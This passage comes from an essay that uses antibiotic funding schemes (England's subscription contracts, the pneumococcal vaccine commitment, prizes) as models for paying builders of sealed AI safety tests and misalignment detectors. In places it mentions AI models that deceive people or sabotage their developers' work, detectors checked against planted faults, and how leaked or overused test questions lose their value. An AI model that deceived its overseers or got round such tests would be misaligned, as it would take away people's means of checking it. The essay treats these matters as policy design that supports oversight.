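Builders will also ask for more if they doubt that the funder will pay. Evans and colleagues point to the Superconducting Super Collider, which the US Congress funded and then cancelled after construction had begun. If builders see a 20% chance that the funder will back out, they will ask for $15 million instead of $12 million. Putting the money in a locked account at the start might be cheaper than offering a larger sum.

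The example simplifies by assuming that the builder spends everything at once, the chance of failure is known, and running the test costs nothing. It also treats a release decision in five years as worth as much as one today. If the company makes two release decisions a year and discounts them at 4%, the upper bound falls to about $14.8 million, and even the two-year wait becomes too expensive.

### The return to countries that pay

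Towse and Silverman Bonnifield estimate the benefits of paying for new antibiotics in *G7 investments in new antibiotics would pay off for everyone*, an article from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a London research organisation. They consider a programme that brings 18 new antibiotics to market over 30 years, at $4.5 billion each, which is Outterson's $4.2 billion adjusted for inflation. For every dollar spent over the 30 years, the benefits range from $11 in the UK to $28 in the United States and Japan. Over the first ten years, they range from $2.50 to $6. The programme would save about 1.17 million lives in the G7 countries and the EU.

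The results assume that doctors hold each drug back for four years, after which it reduces deaths from the six most dangerous kinds of resistant bacteria by 5% a year, an effect that weakens by 2% a year as resistance grows. They also assume that deaths rise by 2% a year without new drugs. A year of healthy life is valued at $100,000 in the United States and $24,800 in the UK, which explains much of the gap between the two countries. If each drug reduced deaths by only 2%, the American return would fall from $28 to $11. The philanthropic organisations Schmidt Futures and Founders Pledge funded the American calculation, on which the others build.

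A more detailed version for the EU gave a ratio of just under 15 to 1 over 30 years, instead of 18 to 1, according to OHE's *R&D for new drugs to tackle AMR is a high-return investment*.

Such ratios suggest that the average new antibiotic is worth far more than it costs, even if several of the assumptions are too generous. However, they include the benefits of any drugs that companies would have developed without the programme. Some drugs may also not be worth buying even if the average one is. Brassel and colleagues cite estimates of a new antibiotic's value to American society that range from $0.5 billion for middle-ear infections to $12.2 billion for pneumonia caught in hospital. If the United States paid in proportion to its economy, its share of Outterson's $4.2 billion would be about $1.9 billion, which is well below the estimated value of the pneumonia drug but almost four times that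 of the ear-infection drug.

### Kinds of value that sales miss

A price per dose reflects, at best, the benefit to the patient who takes it. Brassel and colleagues list several benefits to other people, three of which have close counterparts in AI. (The drug industry's British trade body paid for their report, and a longer list of benefits supports higher payments.)

**Insurance.** A drug on the shelf protects against an emergency that may never come. Brassel and colleagues cite a study estimating that a new antibiotic for the bacterial infections that follow influenza would be worth $2 billion to $4 billion to the UK if doctors saved it entirely for a pandemic. Similarly, an AI company could keep a test sealed until it discovers that a model already in use has been deceiving people, then use the test to find out which of its other models do the same. If there is a 2% chance of needing the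 test and it would then prevent $100 million of harm, the insurance is worth $2 million. But there are no good records from which to estimate the chance of needing it.

**Keeping other tools effective.** When a second antibiotic replaces some uses of the first, resistance to the first grows more slowly. A second AI test can slow the main test's loss of value in the same way. In the example, each routine check that moves to another test before the first release preserves about $0.80 million of the main test's value. This benefit is the easiest of the three to measure, because it can be calculated from the wear per use and the number of uses that move. It disappears if the two tests are so alike that using one also wears out the other.

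**Making risky activity possible.** Antibiotics let surgeons and cancer doctors offer treatments that infection would otherwise make too dangerous. Similarly, a company might let a model work unsupervised on hospital records only if it has a reliable test to check the model first. The company can estimate part of the test's value from its own accounts. A test that lets a product earning $1 million a week launch three weeks sooner is worth $3 million to the company. The gain to society may be smaller, since some of that income would have gone to competitors and the test may sometimes pass a dangerous model.

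A funder can't simply add these values together, because a test kept sealed for an emergency doesn't replace any routine checks. Brassel and colleagues warn of the same problem with antibiotics and recommend deciding how doctors will use a drug before estimating its value.

Even with that settled, the measurement may fail. NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the English health service, commissioned detailed models of two antibiotics, but its committee concluded that the models missed many of the wider benefits. The committee added 30% to the value of one drug and 50% to the other. Those percentages were expert judgements, and an AI funder would have to rely on judgement even more.

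### What AI evaluations cost

Most of the costs that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 are for running tests, and mainly tests of ability instead of safety. They vary enormously:

| Evaluation | What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GardenBench | A full run of about 100 everyday tasks | Under $50 |
| EarthVerse | One model on a test of earth science | $43 to $3,272 |
| GAIA | One leading model on a test of general assistants | $2,829 |
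| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra on a test of reasoning | $26,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests | About $40,000 |
| AutoformBench | Nine models on a test of formal mathematics | $125,606 |

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for GardenBench and ARC-AGI-3. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives those for GAIA and the leaderboard. The costs of the other two tests come from those tests' own reports.

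The price of running a test depends on the model, the software around it and how many runs fail, as well as the number of questions. In *EarthVerse* (2026), one OpenAI model achieved about 98% of the score of a larger one at 44% of the cost. Hugging Face describes a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, depending on the software around the model. In *AutoformBench* (2026), unsuccessful runs accounted for 62% of the bill, and more than half went on tasks that at most one of the nine models could solve. A test hard enough to remain useful for a few years will therefore tend to be expensive to run at first.

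Ten runs at $26,000 would add only $260,000 to the cost of the hypothetical test. But Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite research that the cost of testing leading models is rising by a factor of three to 18 each year. Even if it only tripled each year, a $26,000 run would cost about $700,000 after three years and $2.1 million after four, more than the value the test adds to a release decision. This may be too pessimistic, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running one well-known coding test had stayed about level. The uncertainty is still a good reason to pay running costs separately as they arise, so that the builder doesn't have to guess them years ahead. Separate payment would also help small research groups, which high prices are likely to exclude, according to the same paper.

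There is less evidence on the cost of building a test. At the prices that AI companies pay for training tasks, 1,000 tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million. The $6 million in the example is therefore high for a set of questions, though it could be realistic for a detector that needs years of research. Tests also have to be replaced. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the cost of writing questions that still challenge the best models may rise faster and faster as those models improve, because few experts can write them and each expert needs years of training. If so, a funder who bases the payment for a replacement test on the cost of the first one will offer too little.

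### Why the value of a safety tool is harder to establish

The $2 million that the hypothetical test adds to each release decision has to come from somewhere. One way to estimate it is:

value = (chance of a serious fault × chance that the test catches it × harm avoided) − (chance that a sound model fails × cost of the delay)

Suppose that one model in 50 reaches the test with a serious fault that other checks have missed. The test catches half of these, and each would have done $250 million of harm. It also fails 5% of sound models, which costs $10 million each time. The value is then $2.5 million minus $0.49 million, or about $2 million. The result changes greatly with the first number:

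| Models with a serious fault | Value for one decision | Value for ten decisions at 5% wear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $5.8 million | $46 million |
| 1 in 50 | $2.0 million | $16 million |
| 1 in 200 | $0.13 million | $1 million |

A company can work out the cost of a delay from its accounts, and the false alarm rate by running the test on models it has good reason to trust. Planted faults, like those in AuditBench, give some idea of how many real ones the test would catch. The share of models with serious faults and the harm they would do are much harder to find out, because nobody sees what a model would have done if the test stops its release, and a model that passes and causes no harm may have been safe all along.

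Drug trials compare patients who take a medicine with similar patients who don't, and health services have an agreed way to price a year of healthy life. AI developers have no comparable way to price a deception or a sabotaged experiment. The difference is smaller for antibiotics than for most drugs, because antibiotic trials usually show only that a new drug is no worse than an old one, but doctors can still count cures and deaths. The value of a safety test also depends on the buyer's conduct as well as on the tool, because a test is worth nothing if the company would release the model whatever the result.

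Cost is easier to estimate than value, so a funder should probably start from the lower bound. It then needs to know only whether the tool is clearly worth more than that, not its exact value. For antibiotics, Brassel and colleagues similarly recommend a minimum payment based on cost, with additions for drugs of higher value.

### How a wrong payment shows

If the payment is too small, few serious builders will try. Some who do may deliver a tool and then neglect it, or go out of business as Achaogen did. The makers of an underpaid AI test might stop replacing overused questions, or move their best people to better-paid work producing training tasks.

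Sales figures can reveal underpayment before companies fail. *Bridging the fair share gap for antibacterial innovation* (Goh, McEnany and colleagues, 2025) updates Outterson's work and arrives at a target of $363 million a year for ten years, with a range of $258 million to $562 million. It compares this target with G7 and EU sales of the two best-selling recent antibiotics, which earned $336 million and $219 million in 2024. Neither had reached its target for the whole period since launch, and other new antibiotics did worse. A guarantee would only have to make up the difference between sales and the target.

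A funder may also lack applicants because the tool is impossible to build, the terms are unattractive, or builders don't trust the funder. The funder can easily ask builders why they declined, but they have a reason to blame the price, since doing so could lead to a higher offer. The funder could instead raise its offer every year until someone accepts, but builders who expect this will wait.

Overpayment is harder to notice because the tool arrives and everyone involved is pleased. Signs of it may include many builders offering nearly identical tests, or profits far above what investors needed. Brassel and colleagues describe another sign in drug payments, where the points experts award for a drug's value may drift upwards until almost every product earns the highest payment. They recommend a second assessment after three to five years. Many AI tests will be out of date by then, so a funder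 would need to review the builder's accounts and the test's results after perhaps one year, under rules agreed before the work begins. Without such rules, builders will expect the funder to cut the payment after they have spent their money, and will ask for more at the start.

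## Paying a fixed fee for access

A funder that has settled on a sum can pay it through a subscription, a delinked payment of a fixed annual fee for access to the tool. The maker gets a steady income, and the funder can stop paying if the maker neglects the tool. Britain was the first country to pay for antibiotics entirely this way. It has had two drugs under contract since 2022, and contracts under a larger scheme are due to begin in early 2027.

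### The contracts of 2022

NHS England and NICE launched a pilot in July 2019 and chose two drugs in December 2020: cefiderocol, from the Japanese company Shionogi, and ceftazidime–avibactam, from Pfizer. Both treat severe infections that resist many other drugs. The contracts began in July 2022, according to NHS England's *The Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model* (2023), so the first payment came three years after the pilot's launch.

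NICE usually judges a medicine by how much it improves the health of the patients who take it. For these two drugs, it also tried to count the benefits to everyone else, which NICE believes no other assessment body had attempted. These estimates, including the percentages the committee added by judgement, guided the price negotiations.

Pharmaceutical Technology reports a ceiling of £10 million a year for each drug and an initial term of three years, extendable to ten. About 1,700 patients a year would be eligible for the drugs, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First two antimicrobial drugs funded by NHS subscription payment scheme*. If both drugs reached the ceiling, the NHS would pay about £11,800 a year per eligible patient, though the fee also buys assurance that the drugs will be available to people who fall ill later.

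### Points and payment bands

A detailed valuation of every new antibiotic would have been slow, so NHS England and NICE replaced it with a points score for the wider scheme. NICE's *UK Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model* lists 17 criteria in three groups: how well the drug works and how badly patients need it, its pharmacological benefits, and its benefits to the health system. A panel of experts gives the drug up to 100 points on each criterion. The heaviest criterion counts for 12.2% of the total and the lightest for 2.7%, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. The weighted total determines the fee, as set out in the final guidance, NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*:

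| Share of the maximum score | Type of drug | Annual fee in England |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Breakthrough | £20 million |
| 70–79% | Critical | £15 million |
| 60–69% | Priority | £10 million |
| 50–59% | Important | £5 million |

A drug that scores below 50% gets no subscription, and its maker has to sell it in the usual way. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own fees.

Because the fee rises in steps, a small difference in judgement can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a drug scores 69% in total and the panel gives it 10 more points on the heaviest criterion. The total rises to just over 70%, and the fee goes from £10 million to £15 million a year, an extra £75 million over 15 years. Some respondents to NHS England's consultation suggested a range of payments within each band, which would make the steps smaller.

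OHE's *Proposals for a Novel UK Antimicrobial Subscription Model* raises a more serious problem. To score well on clinical effectiveness, a drug needs evidence from randomised trials in patients with resistant infections. OHE considers such trials almost impossible to run, partly because they raise ethical problems and partly because too few patients have these infections. A drug that scored nothing on the heaviest criterion would have to average 91% on the rest to reach the top band. (The ABPI, the trade body for Britain's drug industry, paid for OHE's report.)

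A panel that scored AI safety tests would face the same difficulty, because there are few confirmed cases of a model sabotaging its developer's work. The panel would probably have to accept results on models with planted faults, like those in AuditBench, instead.

### From the 2023 proposals to the final terms

The final guidance, published in May 2024, kept most of what NHS England had proposed in July 2023, including the four bands and the 15-year maximum contract length. The proposals tied the end of the contract to the drug's patent, whereas the final terms let the contract run until the company loses either its patent or its regulatory protection from copies. The first round accepted only drugs that worked against bacteria in the most urgent group on the World Health Organization's priority list, although the proposals would have admitted drugs that worked against any bacterium on the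 list.

The contract lasts three years at first. The NHS can then extend it by up to three years at a time. It can also move the drug to a higher or lower band as its value changes, or end the contract if the drug is no longer worth a subscription.

In return for the fee, the company must guarantee supply and report on its performance. It cannot pay its sales staff according to how much of the drug they sell. Its promotion must be educational, and it must tell the NHS its plans for promotion in advance. It also needs an independent assessment of its manufacturing, since antibiotic waste from factories can lead to resistance.

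Hospitals still buy the drug through wholesalers. Under the 2023 proposals, the company keeps this sales income, and every quarter the NHS tops it up to a quarter of the annual fee. If the fee is £10 million, the NHS adds £2.1 million in a quarter when hospitals buy £0.4 million of the drug and £1.5 million when they buy £1 million, so the company gets £2.5 million either way. Because the seller's income doesn't depend on what users pay, a payer can charge users enough to discourage waste without giving the seller a reason to encourage it.

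### A two-and-a-half-year tender

NHS England invited bids on 12 August 2024. Its notice, *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England* (2024), gave an estimated total value of £1.896 billion, a start date of 1 April 2026 and a maximum length of 16 years, one year more than in the guidance. England's budget for this round is £100 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*, enough for five drugs in the top band or 20 in the bottom one. Over 16 years, the budget comes to £1.6 billion, and the rest of the estimate is presumably for the other three nations.

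The start date then slipped. In September 2025, the UK government expected contract offers in spring 2026, according to its *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025). By June 2026, Hodgson (2026), in *Antimicrobials*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, expected awards in November and contracts from the first quarter of 2027. The latest progress report, published on 4 December in the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK 5-year action plan for AMR* (2026), confirms that contracts will start in 2027, as Marshall (2026) reports in *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*. It also acknowledges that the national plan as a whole is not yet having the impact the government expected.

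NHS England chose this tender procedure partly because it was expected to take only six to eight months. From invitation to first contract, it will have taken about two and a half years. An antibiotic can still be useful after such a delay, but the questions in an AI test might become too easy for new models before the first payment arrived. A funder of AI tests would have to judge bids within weeks, or choose the test makers first and have them write the questions once they have a contract.

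### Judging the results so far

NHS England declared the pilot a success in July 2023, a year after the contracts began. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (June 2025), a report by members of Parliament, listed the "world-leading" subscription model among the government's successes. Critics have objected that this praise came before there were data on results. They are right if success means more new antibiotics. But the pilot was also meant, more narrowly, to test a way of valuing an antibiotic and a way of paying for it, and to give other countries an example. It produced two valuations and two working contracts.

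There is little evidence on use. A survey about the pilot went to the 753 infection consultants in English hospitals, and only 235 answered. They reported using more cefiderocol after the pilot began, which is good if patients who needed the drug had been going without it, but not if doctors gave it to people whom an older drug would have cured. The consultants did not expect the scheme to reduce the use of carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics that doctors are trying to conserve. About 58% predicted that the scheme would stimulate research.

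The companies promised a reliable supply in their contracts, but showing that supply improved would require comparing shortages of these two drugs with shortages of similar drugs sold by the dose. In February 2025, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, asked the government to consider how it would track and publish the scheme's results, including any effect on research. The government's progress report that September repeated the request and gave a timetable for the new contracts, but included no results from the old ones.

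The pilot can't have caused anyone to develop cefiderocol or ceftazidime–avibactam, because both already existed. Any effect on investment must come from the hope of future contracts. A company's statement that the scheme persuaded it to invest would be weak evidence, since companies want the payments to continue. A rise in early research after 2024 would be more convincing, but antibiotics take so long to develop that the answer may not be clear for years.

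### Doubts about size and duration

NHS England received 49 replies to its consultation, from drug companies, universities, charities, clinicians and others. About 95% agreed with the purpose of the scheme, according to NHS England's summary of the replies, *Antimicrobial products subscription model*. Many of the doubts were about money. Some respondents questioned whether the fees were large enough to encourage research, and many thought very few drugs would reach the higher bands.

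The fees look reasonable for a country of Britain's size. Goh and colleagues set a target of $363 million a year for a new antibiotic from the G7 and EU countries together. The UK has about 6% of their combined economy, so its share is roughly £17 million. If the other three UK nations pay in proportion to their populations, a drug in the second band will earn about £18 million a year across the UK, and one in the bottom band about £6 million. Britain would therefore pay its full share for the better drugs and about a third of its share for the least valuable.

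The contracts' short length is a bigger weakness. Some respondents thought that three years gave investors too little certainty, and that Britain would need ten-year contracts to pay its share. The NHS intends to extend the contracts until the drug loses its protection from copies, but it has no obligation to do so. If a drug earns £15 million a year and an investor thinks each three-year extension is 80% likely, the investor will expect about £117 million over ten years, instead of the £150 million that a ten-year contract would pay. Other respondents worried that long contracts would give companies little reason to keep innovating.

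Several of the suppliers' concerns would apply equally to AI. If demand rose suddenly, supplying the drug could cost more than the contract pays, and small companies might struggle to finance the stock they have to hold. Many respondents also wanted to know what would end a contract, whether there would be notice, and whether a company could appeal.

No contract with Britain alone, however generous, can pay for a new antibiotic. The ABPI's Paul Catchpole described the scheme as "ultimately a local one", and the ABPI's *UK antibiotic subscription model key to supporting antibiotic investment* calls for similar, coordinated schemes in other countries.

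### Sweden, the EU and the United States

Sweden's Public Health Agency began a much smaller pilot in 2020 to keep existing antibiotics available. Swedish hospitals needed so little of certain drugs that companies had hardly any reason to stock them. The agency guaranteed sellers at least 4 million kronor (roughly $400,000) a year for each of five drugs. In return, the sellers had to keep an agreed stock in the country and deliver it quickly. Hospitals paid for what they used, and the state made up any shortfall. A company whose sales passed the minimum kept the extra income, so the payment was only partly delinked from use.

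The pilot ran until the end of 2022, and the agency concluded that it had secured access to the drugs. Sweden's guarantee is a small fraction of what a developer needs, so it can keep an existing drug available but will not prompt the development of a new one. An AI regulator could make a similarly modest payment to maintain an existing test.

The pharmaceutical law that the European Union adopted in November 2026 allows member countries to subscribe to antibiotics jointly. A joint subscription could be large enough to influence what companies develop, which few European countries could manage alone. But each country would benefit from a new antibiotic even if others paid for it, so some may stay out. The size of the subscription depends on which countries join, so a developer can't count on the money until they do.

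The largest proposal is the PASTEUR Act, a bill in the US Congress. Its 2023 version would have provided $6 billion for subscriptions, with each contract worth $750 million to $3 billion over up to ten years. The money would cover between two and eight drugs. The smallest contract would be worth almost three times what England will pay for a top-band drug over ten years. Like the British scheme, the bill would pay more for certain drugs, such as those with evidence that they help patients with infections resistant to several drugs. Members of Congress first introduced it in 2020, and it is still a proposal.

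### Paying more for a drug that lasts

A fixed fee pays the seller the same amount each year whether resistance spreads quickly or slowly. Researchers including Chantal Morel and Suzanne Edwards have proposed an antibiotic susceptibility bonus, an extra payment that is larger while resistance to the drug stays low. For example, a company might receive £10 million a year, plus a bonus of £3 million if fewer than 2% of the target bacteria are resistant or £1.5 million if 2% to 5% are.

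If every country paid a fixed fee, a company would have no reason to oversell, even without a bonus. But most countries still pay by the dose, and resistance that arises in one country can spread to others. A bonus gives the company a reason to be careful everywhere.

But resistance may grow through no fault of the seller. England had over 400 resistant infections a week in 2025, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026). Euronews' *Antibiotic-resistant infections hit 400 a week in England despite falling drug use* (2026) reports that people were using fewer antibiotics at the time. The Public Accounts Committee points to other influences, such as foreign travel and badly managed wastewater.

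Suppose careful selling raises the chance of earning the £3 million bonus from 60% to 70%. Being careful is then worth only £0.3 million a year on average, and most of the bonus depends on luck. Investors dislike this uncertainty, so the payer may have to offer more on average than it would as a fixed fee. The payer could reduce the role of luck by comparing resistance to this drug with resistance to closely related drugs. But this comparison will mislead if overuse of one drug makes bacteria resistant to the whole group, because the difference between the drugs will stay small.

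A bonus might suit AI tests better than antibiotics, because the maker of a test can write new questions and so has more control over how long it lasts. But if the bonus depended on the gap in scores between the used and sealed halves of the test, a maker could earn it by leaking both halves. The payer would therefore need to compare the scores with those on someone else's secret questions.

### Draft terms for a held-out AI test

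Suppose a maker agrees to keep 1,000 questions in working order, half for use and half sealed, and to publish each question after 18 months. It would then have to write about 670 new questions a year. At $1,000 each, the first set costs $1 million and the replacements $0.67 million a year. Staff and security cost another $0.5 million a year. The total over three years is about $4.5 million, so a fee of $2 million a year would leave $1.5 million over the three years for the maker's risk and return. The computing cost of each run would be paid separately.

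The payment contract might then have these terms, in addition to the access rules described earlier:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Fee | $2 million a year for three years, paid at the start of each quarter |
| Yearly delivery | About 670 new questions, results within two weeks of an approved run, and a report on wear |
| Fresh questions | Outside reviewers check each batch before use |
| Cuts for poor work | $3,000 for each missing or faulty question, and a full quarter's fee for a leak by the maker |
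| Annual review | The payer can raise or lower the next year's fee by up to 20%, under published criteria |
| End | Six months' paid notice if the test is no longer needed, or immediate termination if the maker sells the questions |

Payment in advance would help small research groups, which may not have the money to write hundreds of questions before they are paid.

Reviewers with no part in writing the questions could check a new batch as follows:

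1. They answer a random sample without seeing the official answers, then investigate every disagreement.
2. They search published material and the maker's earlier tests for the same questions in other words.
3. They run several models on the new questions and on older sealed ones, to see whether the two sets are about equally hard.
4. They divide the approved questions at random between the used and sealed halves, and keep the sealed half themselves.

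Like the penalty for a secret sale, the cut for poor work has to be large enough to make up for faults that nobody notices. Leaving out a question saves $1,000, so a $3,000 cut is enough if the reviewers notice half of all missing or faulty questions.

The payer should not cut the fee just because the used half scores five points higher than the sealed half. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 50%, a gap that large will appear by chance in about 6% of checks even if the test has no wear. Replacing some questions is a sensible precaution at that point, but fining the maker would often punish it for bad luck. A gap of ten points would hardly ever be due to chance, but it might still arise because developers trained on similar tests. The maker should have to replace the worn questions, and the payer should cover the cost if more than 670 are needed in a year.

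The British top-up can also solve a problem with flat fees, which make extra runs free. A developer's first run for each release could be free, and each repeat could cost $150,000. The payer would subtract the repeat charges from what it owes the maker. If developers paid for two repeats in a quarter, they would contribute $300,000 and the payer would add $200,000, so the maker would still get $500,000. A routine check was worth only $100,000 in the earlier example, so developers would stop running such checks. Because the first run is free, no company would have to skip a release test to save money.

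The contract also needs a rule for when the test has stopped being useful. One sign would be that the best models score above 95% on both halves at two successive checks, and another would be that no developer or regulator can name a future decision that the result might change. Low use should not count as a sign, because the payer is paying partly so that the test can be used sparingly. Six months' notice would give the maker time to move its staff to other work and to respond to the payer's reasons before an independent reviewer.

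### How the subscription could fail

A maker with a guaranteed income has reason to do only as much as the payer can measure. It might deliver 670 correct and original questions a year, all about risks that mattered when the contract began. For example, a test of whether chatbots reveal dangerous recipes could pass every check even after developers had become much more worried about agents that sabotage code. The annual review should therefore examine what new failures developers and outside researchers have found, and how many of them the test covers. The payer could also set aside part of the money for other research groups to propose questions, so that it doesn't rely on one maker's idea of what matters.

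The payer may also become dependent on the maker. After three years, developers and regulators will have a record of results from this test and may have written it into their rules. If a replacement would cost $3 million to commission, the maker could demand up to $1 million a year more for the next three years before switching became cheaper. The payer can protect itself by agreeing the price of any extension at the start and by getting the right to give the sealed questions to another firm. The 20% limit on changes to the fee protects the maker, since few other buyers would want a test designed for one payer's rules.

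The third danger is that the payments continue after the test is no longer needed. This is harder to notice with a reserve tool than with an ordinary one, because a test being saved and a test that has become useless both go unused. Officials who chose the test may also prefer renewing it to admitting that it is out of date. Once a year, the payer could have someone run it on a few models with newly planted faults, in a secure setting where no developer sees the questions or the results, so that the test loses almost no value. If a free public test finds the same faults, the payer should give notice that it will end the payments.

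## Prizes, purchase promises and vouchers

A subscription pays for a tool year by year. Funders can also offer a prize, a promise to buy, a lump sum on delivery, or a privilege that the builder can sell. These options differ in what the builder must do to be paid, who bears the loss if the attempt fails, and whether the payment encourages heavy use or publicity, either of which can reduce the value of a reserve tool.

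### A prize that was won and one that lapsed

In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which proposes prizes of $1 million or more for AI projects that benefit the public, cites the contest as a precedent. One team won the prize in 2009, and another that had reached the same accuracy got nothing because it submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

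The $1 million Netflix Prize did not depend on whether Netflix used the winning entry. Netflix never put it into service, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. The winners also had to describe their method publicly, which helped other researchers, but the same requirement would ruin a detector that works only while its method is secret.

The Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. The organisers announced it in 2007, extended the deadline several times, and let it lapse in 2018 without a winner. The teams and their backers bore the cost of the failed attempts, apart from some smaller awards for progress.

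Prizes can attract far more spending than they pay out. Twenty-six teams spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, which one of them won in 2004. Together the teams could win back at most a tenth of what they spent, so a team that cared only about the money would not have entered. Most of them must also have wanted something else, such as fame or a head start in a new industry. The maker of a secret safety test can expect less of either, so a prize for such a test would have to cover much more of the cost.

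A publication rule can also keep out the best builders. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on an AI reasoning contest, counts at least seven organisations with over $1 million in funding that were trying to solve the contest's test. It concludes that prizes for partial progress would not persuade venture-backed start-ups or large AI companies to share their methods. A reserve tool doesn't need a publication rule, so dropping the rule should attract more entrants as well as protect the tool.

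### Judging a prize in private

Netflix's judging method is more useful for reserve tools than its publication rule. Netflix held back about 2.8 million ratings and split them into two halves. Teams could submit predictions once a day and see their accuracy on one half, but only the other half decided the winner. A team would therefore have gained little by tuning its entry to the visible scores.

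A prize for a misalignment detector could work in a similar way:

1. The judges train models with hidden faults, using a public method like AuditBench's, and keep the faults secret.
2. Each builder gets three attempts, in a secure enclave if necessary, and learns only whether its detector passed.
3. The winner deposits a working copy with the judges. The public learns the detector's error rates but not how it works.
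4. Every year the judges try the detector on new models with new faults, and pay the next instalment if it still finds enough of them.

The instalments pay for upkeep, which an ordinary prize does not. They also split the risk that the tool wears out early between the funder and the builder. Suppose the builder in the earlier example, who needed $12 million on success, gets $6 million at once and the rest in three yearly instalments, and thinks the tool has an 80% chance each year of continuing to work. Three instalments of $2 million would be worth only about $3.9 million in total to the builder, so each has to be about $3.07 million. The prize comes to $15.2 million if the tool lasts all three years, which is still below the tool's value of $16.05 million. If the tool fails in the first year, the funder has spent $6 million instead of $12 million.

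Builders will ask for more money if they can lose an instalment because developers overuse their tool. The funder should therefore keep paying when developers have exceeded their permitted runs, provided the builder did nothing wrong.

The losing teams create a problem that most prizes don't have. If five teams build detectors that look for similar patterns, the four that lose will have knowledge that could defeat the winner's detector, and they may want to publish it to get something for their work. The funder could pay the losing teams to hand over their methods in confidence.

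### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why firms may supply too few doses of a vaccine even when donors want it to be widely used. A firm has to pay for research and a factory before it agrees a price. After that, buyers can offer little more than the cost of making another dose, and the firm will accept because the alternative is an idle factory. Firms that foresee this build a small factory or none. Economists call this a hold-up problem. An advance market commitment addresses it by fixing the terms before the firm invests.

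In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme from 2009. Firms competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose, and the donors added a top-up to the first doses each firm sold. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, a proposal for tuberculosis drugs, puts the price including the top-up at $7 a dose.

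The drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million the donors wanted, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, this money would cover about 64 million doses, a little over two years of supply. For the rest of the contract, each firm had to sell at $3.50 or less. Countries contributed at least $0.20 a dose and Gavi paid the rest, according to *Global Financing and Long-Term Technical Assistance for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis*.

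The donors tied each firm's share of the fund to its promised supply because, under a simple subsidy per dose, a single supplier could build a small factory and still collect all of it, only more slowly.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and firms were supplying over 160 million doses a year, enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues report an estimated 700,000 lives saved by 2020. That figure may be too high, because *Re-evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction* estimates that the vaccine could prevent 697,000 deaths (range 359,000 to 1.04 million) among children born between 2000 and 2030 in 112 countries.

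### How much the commitment caused

Countries might have bought the vaccine without the scheme, so some of the vaccine's benefits may not be due to the scheme. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. As a rough guide, they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period with no advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

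Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found faster progress than with earlier vaccines, but named other causes, including a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. A second evaluation for Gavi suggested that demand might have been high anyway. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, agreed that supply had grown but argued that the scheme had not met all its objectives.

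The evidence that the scheme led to new research is much weaker. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, point out that only one new vaccine appeared during the scheme, from the Serum Institute of India, and that project also had substantial push funding. The GSK and Pfizer vaccines were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge. Nagar and colleagues think the American government's $29.2 billion of orders for Covid-19 vaccines probably did speed up research. But demand for those vaccines was enormous anyway, and they built on decades of public research.

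An AI funder should therefore be cautious about relying on a purchase promise alone to get something invented. The vaccine scheme mainly expanded the supply of products that were nearly ready, whereas a reliable misalignment detector may need years of research.

Activists also objected that the $3.50 price was more than a dose cost to make, and both firms later continued to supply doses at the lower price of $2.90. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one firm would probably have taken part for less, but argue that offering too little is a more dangerous mistake than offering too much. Under their assumptions, $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse.

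### Buying access instead of runs

Suppose donors copy the vaccine top-up and promise the builder of the hypothetical private test $200,000 for each of the first 60 runs, which adds up to the $12 million it needs. If each run removes 5% of the test's remaining strength, less than 5% of its original strength is left by the time the builder has earned the full amount.

Paying $1.2 million for each of the first ten runs would not solve the problem. The builder would want the money quickly, so it would offer free runs to anyone who asked. Ten routine checks before the first release would empty the fund and cut the test's value for the release decisions from $16.05 million to about $9.6 million.

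Donors could instead promise to buy access. For example, they might offer $4 million a year for three years to the first maker whose test finds at least 70% of the faults in a set of models it has never seen. The maker would get $12 million whether developers ran the test ten times or never, though waiting for payment would raise the price somewhat. Such a promise amounts to a subscription that the funder offers before the tool exists. It also deals with the hold-up problem, in which buyers wait until the maker has spent its money and then make a low offer. This problem could be severe in AI because only a few companies would buy such a test.

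The vaccine scheme's link between money and capacity is worth copying. The maker of a test should have to show that it can run the test at short notice and replace questions that have lost value through use, because the funder is paying for that readiness.

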